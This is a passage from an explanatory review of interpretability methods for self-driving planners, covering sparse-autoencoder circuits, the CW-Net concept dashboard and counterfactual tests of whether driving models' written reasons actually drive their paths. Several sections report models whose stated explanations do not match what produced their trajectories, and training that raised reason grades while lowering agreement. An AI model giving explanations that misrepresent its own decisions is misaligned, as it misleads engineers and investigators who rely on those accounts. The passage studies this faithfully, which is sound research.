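In July 2026, Motzkus, of the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO and the University of Bamberg, and Bernhard studied two existing planners, GTRS and iPAD, which generate many candidate trajectories, score them and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each aspect of driving, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard placed the SAE just before these heads and looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections from features to heads that accounts for most of the features' influence.

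Testing every feature on every head would take too long, so they began with an estimate. For feature i and head h, with output f_h, they calculated

(∂f_h/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

where z̄ᵢ is the feature's average over the data. They took the features with the largest estimates, replaced each in turn with its average, and measured how far the head's output really moved. Finally, they dropped every connection whose effect was small compared with the strongest one for that head. If three features move a head by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, and the cut-off is a fifth of the strongest, the first two stay in the circuit and the third drops out.

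The features for a car ahead influenced every head. Much of this makes sense, since a car in front limits progress, and Motzkus and Bernhard found that the features influenced the collision heads much more strongly for trajectories that would hit the car. One of these features, number 58, is the source of the shortcut from "car ahead" to the traffic-light score.

This explanation is more specific than a heat map could give, and it suggests testing a camera fault that hides the car ahead but leaves the traffic light visible. But the circuit does not show how much that fault would worsen the driving. Its effects are absolute values, so they don't show whether feature 58 raises or lowers the score. In the benchmark, GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights with the SAE in place, so the shortcut did little visible harm there.

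The method can also miss redundant features. If one "car ahead" feature is replaced while others still signal the car, the score may not change. Grant and colleagues found such redundancy in robot models, where suppressing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. A camera fault could remove all the "car ahead" features at once, so a test that suppresses them one at a time may underestimate the fault's effect.

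Motzkus and Bernhard then used the circuit to change the planner's behaviour. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and scored the new plans on NAVSIM, where the overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Version of GTRS | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.524 |
| 256-feature SAE inserted, nothing suppressed | 0.496 |
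| 256-feature SAE inserted, three features suppressed | 0.593 |
| 1,024-feature SAE inserted, nothing suppressed | 0.552 |

Suppressing the features raised the score by 0.096 compared with the same SAE without suppression, but more than a quarter of that gain only offset the damage from inserting the SAE. Compared with the unmodified planner, the gain was 0.069. A larger SAE improved the score by 0.028 with no features suppressed (last row), so small disturbances at this layer can evidently help by accident. Motzkus and Bernhard do not compare their edit with suppressing three features chosen at random, so the gain may not depend on which features they suppressed.

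The sub-scores show that the planner became more cautious with the three features suppressed. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875 and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 0.918 to 0.972, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. This was an open-loop test, because NAVSIM scores plans for recorded scenes, although Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as better closed-loop behaviour.

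### iPAD's unused rear camera

Removing iPAD's rear camera left the SAE's features unchanged, which is the closest either study comes to a forecast. Motzkus and Bernhard also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera, so tiny changes to its image had no measurable effect on the plan. These results imply that iPAD will plan the same path if the rear camera goes black, freezes or collects mud, which a tester can check.

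Forecasts of this kind are rare because most inspection shows only that an input matters, not what the planner will do without it. If an input has no influence at all, no fault of that sensor will change what the planner does, whereas establishing this by fault injection would need a separate run for each fault, severity and duration.

How broadly the forecast applies depends on why the rear camera has no influence on the plan. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the training data never required the network to use it. If so, an unusual rear image that they did not try might still affect the plan. Another possible explanation is the network's design. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *iPad* that the planner gathers image features around its proposed trajectories. Those usually lie ahead of the car, so the planner may never sample the rear image. In that case, no rear camera fault could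 change the plan, except perhaps when the car reverses. This second explanation is an inference from the design and would need checking in the code, which Guo and colleagues have published.

A tester could check the forecast in two stages. She would first run iPAD on recorded scenes with the rear camera black, frozen, noisy or showing a vehicle that isn't there. She would compare the planned paths rather than the SAE's features, because the features may leave out a small part of the activations. The scenes should include lane changes with a fast car approaching from behind, where the rear view should matter most. The same faults on the front camera should change the path, and if they don't, the test is faulty. She would then repeat the faults in closed loop. Bench2Drive, on which Guo and colleagues also tested iPAD, would be suitable, but a version trained for that benchmark is a different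 network, so she would first have to check that it also ignores its rear camera. A single path that changes by more than the normal variation between runs would refute the forecast for that version.

Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other planners trained on NAVSIM data also ignore the rear view. This is plausible, because the benchmark hardly seems to require one. *SV-WAM* (2026) lists several planners that use only a front camera, one of which scores 88.2 out of 100 on a newer version of NAVSIM, though this score is not directly comparable with the GTRS scores above. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The planner did about as well on NAVSIM as leading planners with live sensor input, but it lost much more on two other benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine. A planner can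 therefore ignore a camera without losing points on NAVSIM, so testing on NAVSIM alone may not reveal the harm.

### Following the features through a sensor fault

No published study appears to track named features through a sensor fault while the car drives in closed loop. The Purdue team edited the contents of fault-free images, and Motzkus and Bernhard removed cameras but used recorded scenes.

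The nearest work is on robot arms. Ahmed and colleagues followed named features while robots attempted tasks in closed loop, and the features changed in recognizable ways when an attempt began to fail. Explaining the failures was harder, and a language model given the record of features named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA. The simulated failures of π0.5 came from moved and rotated objects, not from faulty sensors. Suh and colleagues blacked out and froze the cameras of π0.5, but they recorded its movements and task results, not its features. Combining the two methods on π0.5 would be a sensible first step.

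For driving, the experiment needs a closed-loop simulator and a planner that uses several cameras. One candidate is DrivoR, the planner in Kirby, Boulch and colleagues' *Driving on Registers* (2026). It condenses the camera images into a small set of vectors, each linked to its source camera, and predicts separate scores for aspects such as safety and comfort. It already runs in the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM.

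The researchers would train an SAE on healthy driving and check the names of its features on new scenes. They would then freeze the front camera just as the car ahead starts to brake. Reading the features doesn't require inserting the SAE into the planner, so the car can drive as it normally would. At every step, the simulator can render the image that a working camera would have delivered from the car's current position. Running the planner on both images gives a matched pair of feature lists, even after the faulty car has drifted from where a healthy one would be.

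Suppose the "car ahead" features stay active during the freeze, a "braking" feature stays off, and the car holds its speed. As in the frozen-camera crash, the planner may have relied on the old image or mostly continued the motion in its ego status. To find out which, the researchers would insert the SAE and replace the image-related features with their values from the healthy image, first one at a time and then as a group, because of the redundancy. If the planner now brakes, the frozen image had kept it from braking. If it still doesn't brake, it may be relying on ego status, or the SAE may have failed to capture the information that matters. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found in image recognition that the features most important for reconstruction need not be the most useful for the task. Replacing the whole activation vector instead of the SAE's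 features would show whether the planner was relying on ego status or the SAE had missed the information.

This would explain one fault response. To test whether the features can also predict others, the researchers would have to write down a forecast from them before each run, with faults and scenes they had not used before, such as a frozen side camera during a lane change. They would then compare these forecasts with ones made from a simple table of earlier fault tests. If the table's forecasts are just as accurate, reading the features does not improve prediction, although it may still help an engineer find where in the network a known failure begins.

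## Making the planner decide through named concepts

Researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder after training, and the names may not fit. In a design called a concept bottleneck, developers choose the concepts before training, such as "close to cyclist", and build the network so that every decision has to pass through units trained to represent them. If the design works as intended, an engineer can read the reasons for a decision directly from those units.

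*Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) trained a concept layer on sequences of driving scenes while the network learned to predict control commands. Echterhoff and colleagues report that the layer performed competitively with unnamed visual features. They suggest using it, for example, to find out whether a driver who starts leaving a different gap to the car ahead is reacting to something on the road or has changed preference.

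The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds a bottleneck to a planner that already works. MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed it and have tested it in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described the first version, and *Nature* published the final paper on 2 September 2026.

### Replacing the last layer

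CW-Net modifies a planner that receives a scene description, s, instead of sensor data, so the planner is not end-to-end. A separate perception module produces s, which covers the car itself, other road users, the map and the route.

From this description, a generator G proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ, and an encoder H condenses the scene into a vector h. A second encoder, E, combines h with each candidate in turn, giving one vector zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ) per candidate. Finally, a reward layer R turns each zᵢ into a score for how closely the candidate resembles what a human driver would do. The car follows the candidate with the highest score:

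chosen i = argmaxᵢ R(E(h, τᵢ))

CW-Net removes R and puts two layers in its place. A concept classifier, C, converts zᵢ into a list of numbers, one for each concept, and a new reward layer, R′, calculates the score from those numbers alone:

chosen i = argmaxᵢ R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

A dashboard in the car shows the concept values of the chosen candidate as percentages, for example 72% for "close to another vehicle" and 12% for "close to cyclist".

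Motional trained the original planner on 80 hours of expert driving, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour. When Kenny and colleagues added CW-Net, they left the parameters of G, H and E unchanged and trained only the two new layers, C and R′. C learned from scenes labelled by type, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". R′ learned to pick the same candidate as the original planner, even when that choice was a mistake, because CW-Net is meant to explain the existing planner.

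### Driving scores and concept accuracy

An explanation layer is of little use if it makes the car drive worse. Kenny and colleagues reported that adding CW-Net changed every measure of the planner's performance by less than 1% in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, although two measures in their supplementary table differ by slightly more (1.1% to 1.3%). Tomov (2026) repeats the figure of less than 1% in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the published paper. Inserting a sparse autoencoder reduced performance far more in the robot model π0.5, which had not been retrained to work with it.

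The concept classifier performed much worse. In the 2024 version, its average accuracy on new data was 54%, with a recall of 77% (the share of true cases it finds) and a precision of 23% (the share of its positive answers that are right). If a concept with exactly these figures were true in 100 scenes, the classifier would find it in 77 of them but also report it in about 258 scenes where it was false (77/0.23 − 77). About three out of four reports of that concept shown to a driver would therefore be false.

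MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says that the researchers trained the concepts on 130 million labelled examples and that a dataset this large makes the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings. The 2024 figures do not support such a strong claim. A later classifier may do better, but The Rundown's newsletter report *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published validation results still show classification errors.

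### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in a self-driving car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher also in the car. In three situations, the dashboard display gave the driver reason to doubt a belief they had formed about the car.

The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over, moved the car farther from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The concept's value fell, and the car drove on. Kenny and colleagues fitted the concept's value against the car's speed across their tests, and the fit accurately predicted when the car stopped and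 started here.

This supports the view that the parked cars were the cause, with two reservations. Moving the self-driving car also changed its position relative to the zone, so towing the parked cars away would have been a cleaner test. The car was also running a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts run alongside the decision and don't influence it. The evidence therefore comes from moving the car, not from the argument that the concepts must be the reasons because the decision passes through them.

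At another location, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When Kenny and colleagues removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again. They aligned the time courses of the two stops and measured the distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when this concept rose above 50%.

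The repeat run rules out the cone as the cause of the stop, but it doesn't prove the concept caused it, because something else at that spot could have raised the concept's value and separately stopped the car. With CW-Net, an engineer could test this more directly by holding the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" at zero for every candidate and checking whether the planner still chooses to stop.

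In the last case, the driver approached a cyclist several times, switching on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The cyclist crossed the road, swayed or stood still. The car stopped for him every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

Later analysis justified the caution. It showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit him. A rule-based backup system had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

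This is the strongest case for CW-Net, because a tester who only watched the car would have recorded a success in every run. The low concept value gave the driver a reason to doubt that the planner was responsible for the successes, and the analysis confirmed that doubt. The finding also supports the prediction that the car will probably hit the cyclist if the backup fails, which would be too dangerous to test with a real person.

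The dashboard did not explain why the car stopped, because it displays the planner's concepts and the planner did not control the braking in these runs. An investigator who used the dashboard to explain the whole car's behavior would have been misled.

### Whether the explanations help people predict the car

One safety driver's experience is weak evidence, so Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study of 120 people. With each situation, one group got CW-Net's explanation and a control group got a generic one, so that both had something to read. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 without it, a large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

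The study measured whether people gave up a wrong belief, which is easier than predicting what the car will do next. Someone who is told that the car stopped because it was "close to another vehicle" will agree less that it stopped because of the passenger zone. The rating would probably fall even if the displayed concept were wrong. In all three situations, the researchers already had evidence that the driver was mistaken. Because the classifier has low precision, testing situations where the driver is right and the displayed concept is wrong would be just as important. This would measure how many people give up a correct belief after seeing the display.

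The studies in the published paper come closer to testing prediction. The Rundown describes one with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed responses from 99 people who passed attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, a harder comparison than a generic explanation. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. MIT News says the online studies used real situations from Las Vegas roads.

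However, The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car by hand in the larger study's public-road recordings. The recordings are therefore open-loop for the planner and can't show whether a person in the car would notice a warning and act in time. The Rundown also reports that the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept with few scenarios and one type of planner, and mentions that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. At 15 m/s, a car travels 30 m while its driver spends two seconds working out what 35% means.

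### What causal faithfulness covers

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. This is true of the main version of CW-Net in the sense that R′ receives only the concept values, so two candidates with identical values must get identical scores. Heat maps and lists of sparse autoencoder features don't provide that guarantee.

It doesn't follow that the largest percentage on the dashboard is the reason for the choice. The planner compares candidates, and a concept that has the same value for all of them may cancel out. Suppose R′ simply adds 2 times the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" to 3 times the value for "close to another vehicle", and there are two candidates:

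| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.7 |
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3.3 |

The planner chooses to stop, and the dashboard shows 60% and 70%. The stop won only because of "approaching stopped vehicle". Being close to another vehicle added 2.1 to both trajectories' scores, so it had no effect on the choice, but a driver reading the dashboard would reasonably conclude that it mattered most. A display that compared the chosen trajectory with the best rejected one would avoid this mistake.

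Some concept labels describe only the scene. A nearby cyclist, for example, is nearby whichever trajectory the planner is considering. A perfect classifier for such a label would give every candidate trajectory the same value, so R′ could not use that value alone to rank them. The choice has to come from concepts that depend on the trajectory, as "approaching" may, or from differences in value that the label doesn't define, which would raise the question of what those values mean.

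Differences of this kind are examples of leakage, a known weakness of concept bottlenecks in which a concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the classifier gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a value of 0.6 when the vehicle is a car and 0.9 when it is a bus. With a threshold of 0.5, both answers are correct. But if the original planner kept a greater distance from buses, R′ can learn to do so whenever the value is near 0.9. The driver sees 90% and assumes it means a higher probability that a vehicle has stopped. The decision did pass through the named unit, but R′ kept the extra distance because the vehicle was a bus, which the dashboard doesn't show.

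In the published figures, the layer's positive answers are wrong three times out of four, yet it can reproduce the original driving to within about 1%. This raises some suspicion of leakage, which would explain the result because the values could be useful to R′ even where the names don't fit. But the candidates may all be reasonable, so that choosing a different one hardly changes the score, or R′ may have learned to give less weight to concepts that are often wrong.

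An engineer could round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches R′ and see how much the planner's choices change. If they barely change, the planner needed little more than the yes-or-no answers. If they change a lot, she should check whether the lost detail reflected the classifier's uncertainty, which would be legitimate, or something unrelated to the concept's name, such as the difference between cars and buses.

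Even without leakage, CW-Net doesn't explain why its concepts have the values they do, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. In the traffic cone case, it linked the stop to training scenes with stopped vehicles but could not show what in the present scene resembled them. Its predecessor, PW-Net, compared each situation with specific example scenes, and Kenny and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

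The cyclist failure could have several causes, and the right repair depends on which one is responsible. Kenny and colleagues trace the failure to missing input features, but elsewhere in the same preprint they suggest that the training data may contain too few cyclists or that the training method may have handled rare cases badly. A value below 1% is consistent with all three causes, so it can't be used to choose a repair. Adding more cyclist scenes, for example, would not help a planner that receives no usable information about cyclists.

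The concepts also explain only the choice among the candidates. If the generator never produces a path around an obstacle, R′ cannot select one, and the concept values will not show what was missing. Kenny and colleagues traced the problem in a fourth case, which they left out of their main results, to the trajectory generator.

### Maps and detected objects instead of concepts

UniAD and VAD produce maps, detected objects and predicted movements before they plan a trajectory. These outputs are easier to check than concepts because they refer to specific places and times. A value of 35% for "approaching stopped vehicle", by contrast, doesn't identify the vehicle or how far away it is.

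However, the plan may not depend on these outputs. In the test where blank images barely changed VAD's path, its empty list of objects would have alerted an engineer to a dead camera but would have been a poor guide to what the car was about to do. CW-Net's concepts do determine its choice, but they contain little detail about the road.

The two kinds of output are most useful together. Kenny and colleagues' dashboard also had a map of the detected objects and the planned trajectory. In the cyclist case, the map showed the cyclist but the value for "close to cyclist" was below 1%, which suggests that the information was lost after perception. If the cyclist had been missing from the map too, perception would have been the first place to look.

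### When a sensor fault corrupts the scene

CW-Net receives the scene description after perception has processed the sensor data. If a fault makes that description wrong, the concepts can still faithfully explain the planner's decision, even though the decision was based on an incorrect description.

Neither Kenny and colleagues nor MIT's and Motional's accounts of the published paper report a test with a faulty sensor, but it is possible to predict roughly what the dashboard would show. If a radar echo makes a stationary vehicle appear in the scene, "approaching stopped vehicle" should rise and the car should brake. The driver would see the same concept as in the traffic cone case, where Kenny and colleagues blame the planner. If mud on a camera makes perception miss a cyclist, "close to cyclist" should stay low, as it did in the case where perception had detected the cyclist. The same percentages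 can therefore result from a sensor fault or a planner weakness, which need different repairs.

CW-Net would make part of the fault response easier to calculate. With the parameters of R′, an engineer can work out which candidate wins for any set of concept values, but she can't predict which values a damaged scene will produce, because they depend on E and C, which are as hard to interpret as any other network.

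She can still measure them, because the scene description is readable and she could edit it directly. She could delete the car ahead, move it half a metre sideways or add one that isn't there, and record the concept values and the chosen trajectory. This takes much less work than corrupting camera images, but real perception errors may be less tidy than these edits, like the flickering detections in the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues. She should therefore also corrupt the sensor data, run perception on it and use the resulting scenes.

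A frozen camera would be the hardest fault to spot. In the earlier car-following example, the map would keep showing the car in front 30 m ahead, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" would probably stay low, and the dashboard would be consistent while the real gap closed. The driver would have to look through the windscreen to notice the fault, or the car would need a separate check that the images are still changing.

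## Asking the driving model to explain itself in words

A vision-language-action model can explain its driving in plain words, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". Unlike CW-Net's dashboard, the explanation isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts. An investigator could use the sentence in the car's log to explain a crash, and a developer could give the model faulty images and see how the explanation changes. But the sentence explains the car's behaviour only if it describes what produced the trajectory.

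### How Alpamayo-R1 generates a reason and a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 generates a reason before each trajectory. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, the language model receives the camera images from the past two seconds, the car's recent motion and, in some versions, a route instruction. The reason is about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the model chooses each token based on everything before it.

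A separate network, the trajectory decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them in five to ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. These values determine where the car should be over the next 6.4 seconds. At every refinement step, the decoder can use the language model's stored activations for the images, the past motion and the reason.

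The written reason is therefore only one of the decoder's inputs, and the design doesn't force the decoder to use it. If the images and past motion are enough to plan a good path, the decoder can learn to give the text almost no weight. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also describes models that produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory explicitly depend on the text.

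Writing the reason also took 70 ms of the 99 ms cycle on the graphics processor that NVIDIA used. A version without reasons needed 29 ms per cycle.

### Training the reason and the path to agree

NVIDIA trained the model to plan trajectories and then fine-tuned it on 700,000 video segments with written reasons for the driver's actions. Human annotators wrote some of the reasons, but large models such as GPT-5 wrote most. For each segment, the annotator listed what was visible in the two seconds before the driver acted, such as a stopped car. The annotator then watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's action from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking the two. This order kept annotators from explaining an action by events that came after it.

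But the annotators did not know what the driver was thinking, so each sentence is an observer's account of why a person probably braked or turned. The network learns to imitate such accounts, and even a perfect imitation would not describe the network's own computation.

After this stage, the reason and the path often disagreed. NVIDIA measured this with rule-based software that converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the reason. The score is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the software can't interpret the reason. A small version of the model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 0.62.

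NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several reasons and paths for the same scene, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. One reward came from a large language model that graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the annotator's. The second was the consistency score, and the third scored the path, with penalties for collisions and jerky driving. The table gives the results for the small version of the model. A "close encounter" means that the car came near another road user.

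| Training | Reason grade | Consistency | Path error (ADE) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for good reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus all rewards, including safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows that judging a model by its text can be misleading. Rewarding only the quality of the model's reasons raised their grade by almost half, but the reasons matched the planned motion less often than before.

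### Why agreement does not prove cause

The consistency check does not score the stated reason. If the car stops, "stop for the pedestrian" and "stop for the red light" get the same score. A language model does grade the reasons, but it compares them with the annotator's sentence, not with whatever made the network plan a stop.

A driving network's actions can always match its stated reasons even if it doesn't use those reasons to plan. For example, network A uses the images to write a reason, then plans the path from that reason alone. Network B uses the images to write the reason and, separately, to plan the path. When a car ahead brakes, both write "brake for the car ahead" and brake. If their actions always match their reasons in this way, both have a consistency score of 1. Reinforcement learning could produce either network, because they earn the same reward. A tester can tell them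 apart only by intervening. If the tester replaces the reason with "keep going, the road is clear", network A drives on and network B brakes.

Two driving networks can write the same explanation but behave differently when a sensor fails. Suppose camera noise leads both to write "the road is clear" when there is a car ahead, but the damaged image still contains enough information to plan a stop. Network A plans from its written explanation and hits the car, while network B plans from the image and stops.

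NVIDIA found that training on written reasons improves driving. On difficult scenes, fine-tuning with reasons gave an error of 0.868 m for the best of six planned paths, compared with 0.994 m for fine-tuning on trajectories alone. In 75 simulated scenes, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. These results are a good argument for training on reasons, but they don't show that a particular sentence caused a particular path. Learning to write reasons may have improved driving by improving the features that the decoder takes from the images.

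### Changing the reason while keeping the scene

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had four driving models write their reasoning. They edited the text and had each model plan a new path from the edited version, keeping the images, past motion and random seed the same. They then measured the average distance between the new path and the original.

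Any rewording can shift the path a little, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted it. If a contradictory reason moves the path by 0.7 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.1 m, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 m. They tried five edits:

- deleting the reason
- replacing it with dots of the same token length
- inserting a decision from another scene
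- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"
- negating the decision with a fixed template

For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which is based on nuScenes, and 349 recordings from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The table gives how far the path moved on average, in metres.

| Model and data | Deleted | Dots | Other scene | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blank |
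|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. On PhysicalAI-AV, deleting the reason moved the path 18 times as far as negating it. ORION was also more sensitive to missing text than to a changed decision. A sentence from either model is therefore poor evidence of why the car took its path.

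Alpamayo-1.5 behaved differently. All three changes of meaning moved its path by about half a metre or more, so the text does influence the trajectory. But deleting the reason moved the path hardly more than a paraphrase did. The reason can apparently pull the path off course when it contradicts the images, although it adds little when it agrees with them. This is the redundancy problem again, because the images already contain what the reason describes.

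Reinforcement learning may account for the difference between the two Alpamayo models. Manalu and colleagues describe Alpamayo-R1 as trained only by imitation and Alpamayo-1.5 as trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, although NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1 also covers reinforcement learning. If their description is right, reinforcement learning may have strengthened the influence of the reason's meaning.

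Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the strongest change of meaning, the rewritten decision in Alpamayo-1.5, had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is hard to interpret because the expected movement depends on which decision was edited. If a car travelling at 10 m/s planned to brake at 2 m/s² and the edit changed "stop" to "keep going", a model that fully followed the new text would move its path by 13.5 m on average over 6.4 s. Changing a half-metre nudge to the left into one to the right would move the path by 1 m at most. An average movement of 0.64 m would therefore mean that the model followed the text closely if every edit reversed a nudge, but very weakly if every edit cancelled a stop. The end of Alpamayo-1.5's path moved by 2.1 m on average, more than reversing such nudges could explain, so at least some edits must have changed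 its speed or a larger manoeuvre. A fairer test would report how often the new path carried out the new instruction for each kind of decision.

A planner should disregard a false sentence. If the inserted text is "the path is clear" and the image shows a pedestrian, the safe response is to stop. A weak effect of the text is therefore not a defect in the driving, but it is still a defect in the explanation, because a planner that stops regardless of the sentence did not stop because of it. Scenes with two reasonable options, such as waiting behind a parked bus or passing it, would make a better test because the planner could safely follow either sentence.

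The earlier *CausalDriveBench* result, in which contradictory reasons left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, comes from a single scene. Manalu and colleagues' average of about 0.6 m over 349 recordings is much better evidence for this model.

### Comparing the stated direction with the path

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the planned path ended on the same side as the unedited reason when that reason specified left or right. AutoVLA's path matched its reason in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

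The method behind this result can count a correct reason from the Alpamayo models as a contradiction. Their training data include "nudges", in which the car moves slightly aside within its lane and then returns. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that follows the lane for 60 m ends up 3.6 m to the right of its original heading. If it nudges left by half a metre, its path still ends 3.1 m to the right, and the test records a mismatch. Measuring movement from the lane centre would avoid this. Without that change, the result is a reason to distrust the stated direction, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often that direction is wrong.

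The stated reasons responded well to changes in the images. In 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues used an image generator to remove the object that a model had named as important. The new reasons no longer cited the object as present or relevant, but the new path did not always match them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its stated plan was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

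The reason a driving model states may be more useful as a record of what the network detected than as an explanation of the car's path. If mud on a sensor hides a truck and the model's explanation no longer mentions the truck, this suggests to an engineer that the fault affected detection, but she still has to measure what the car does when the network misses the truck.

### Asking what the model would do

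Existing results give little reason to trust a driving model's answer if an engineer asks what it would do with a frozen front camera instead of testing it. *CausalDriveBench* contains 7,285 questions about driving scenes, including some about what would have happened if, for example, a green light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing. The benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, which may explain part of the low score. Cosmos-Reason 2, the general model on which Alpamayo-1.5 is based, answered 71% correctly, so training for driving seems to have damaged this ability.

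Across 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so the benchmark doesn't prove that answering and planning are unrelated. But a model can plan well without answering especially well, since UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error and ranked seventh on the questions. None of the questions was about a faulty sensor. Injecting the freeze and then questioning the model would test far more directly whether it can explain its behavior when a sensor fails.

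### Written reasons under degraded images

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA used fault injection to test how degraded images affect Alpamayo-R1's reasons. They applied eight kinds of degradation to 1,996 recorded scenes, affecting all the cameras at once, and compared the model's reason and path for each degraded scene with those for the clean images. A reason counted as changed if even one word differed. The tests were open-loop.

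The table shows the path error, measured against the human driver's path, and how often the reason changed. On clean images, the path error was 2.00 m. In the last column, 3 means the path moved three times as far when the reason changed as when it stayed the same.

| Degradation | Path error (ADE) | Reasons changed | Path movement, changed ÷ unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 13.5 |
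| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 12.8 |
| Too bright | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 7.5 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 4.5 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 4.6 |
| Too dark | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 3.2 |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 2.7 |

Across all eight degradations, the clean and degraded paths differed by an average of 21.8 m when the model's stated reason changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. *Lost in Fog* therefore proposes using the stability of the reason to indicate whether the path is reliable.

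Most changes affected the meaning of the reason, not just its wording. In one example, the model's reason with clean camera input was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, but with degraded input it was to keep driving because nothing needed attention. The second reason was worded as confidently as the first. The model generally added no hedging when the input was degraded, so a reader would have had no hint that the camera was failing. The annotators probably wrote few sentences like "the image is too noisy to tell", so the model would have had few examples to imitate.

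Heavier noise weakened the link between reason and path, so an unchanged reason is least reassuring when noise is heaviest. At the highest noise level, the path deviated by 8.6 m on average even when the reason was word-for-word the same. *Lost in Fog* hypothesizes that the language model defaults to phrases common in its training data, while the trajectory decoder depends more directly on the damaged image, but the paper acknowledges that its results are correlational.

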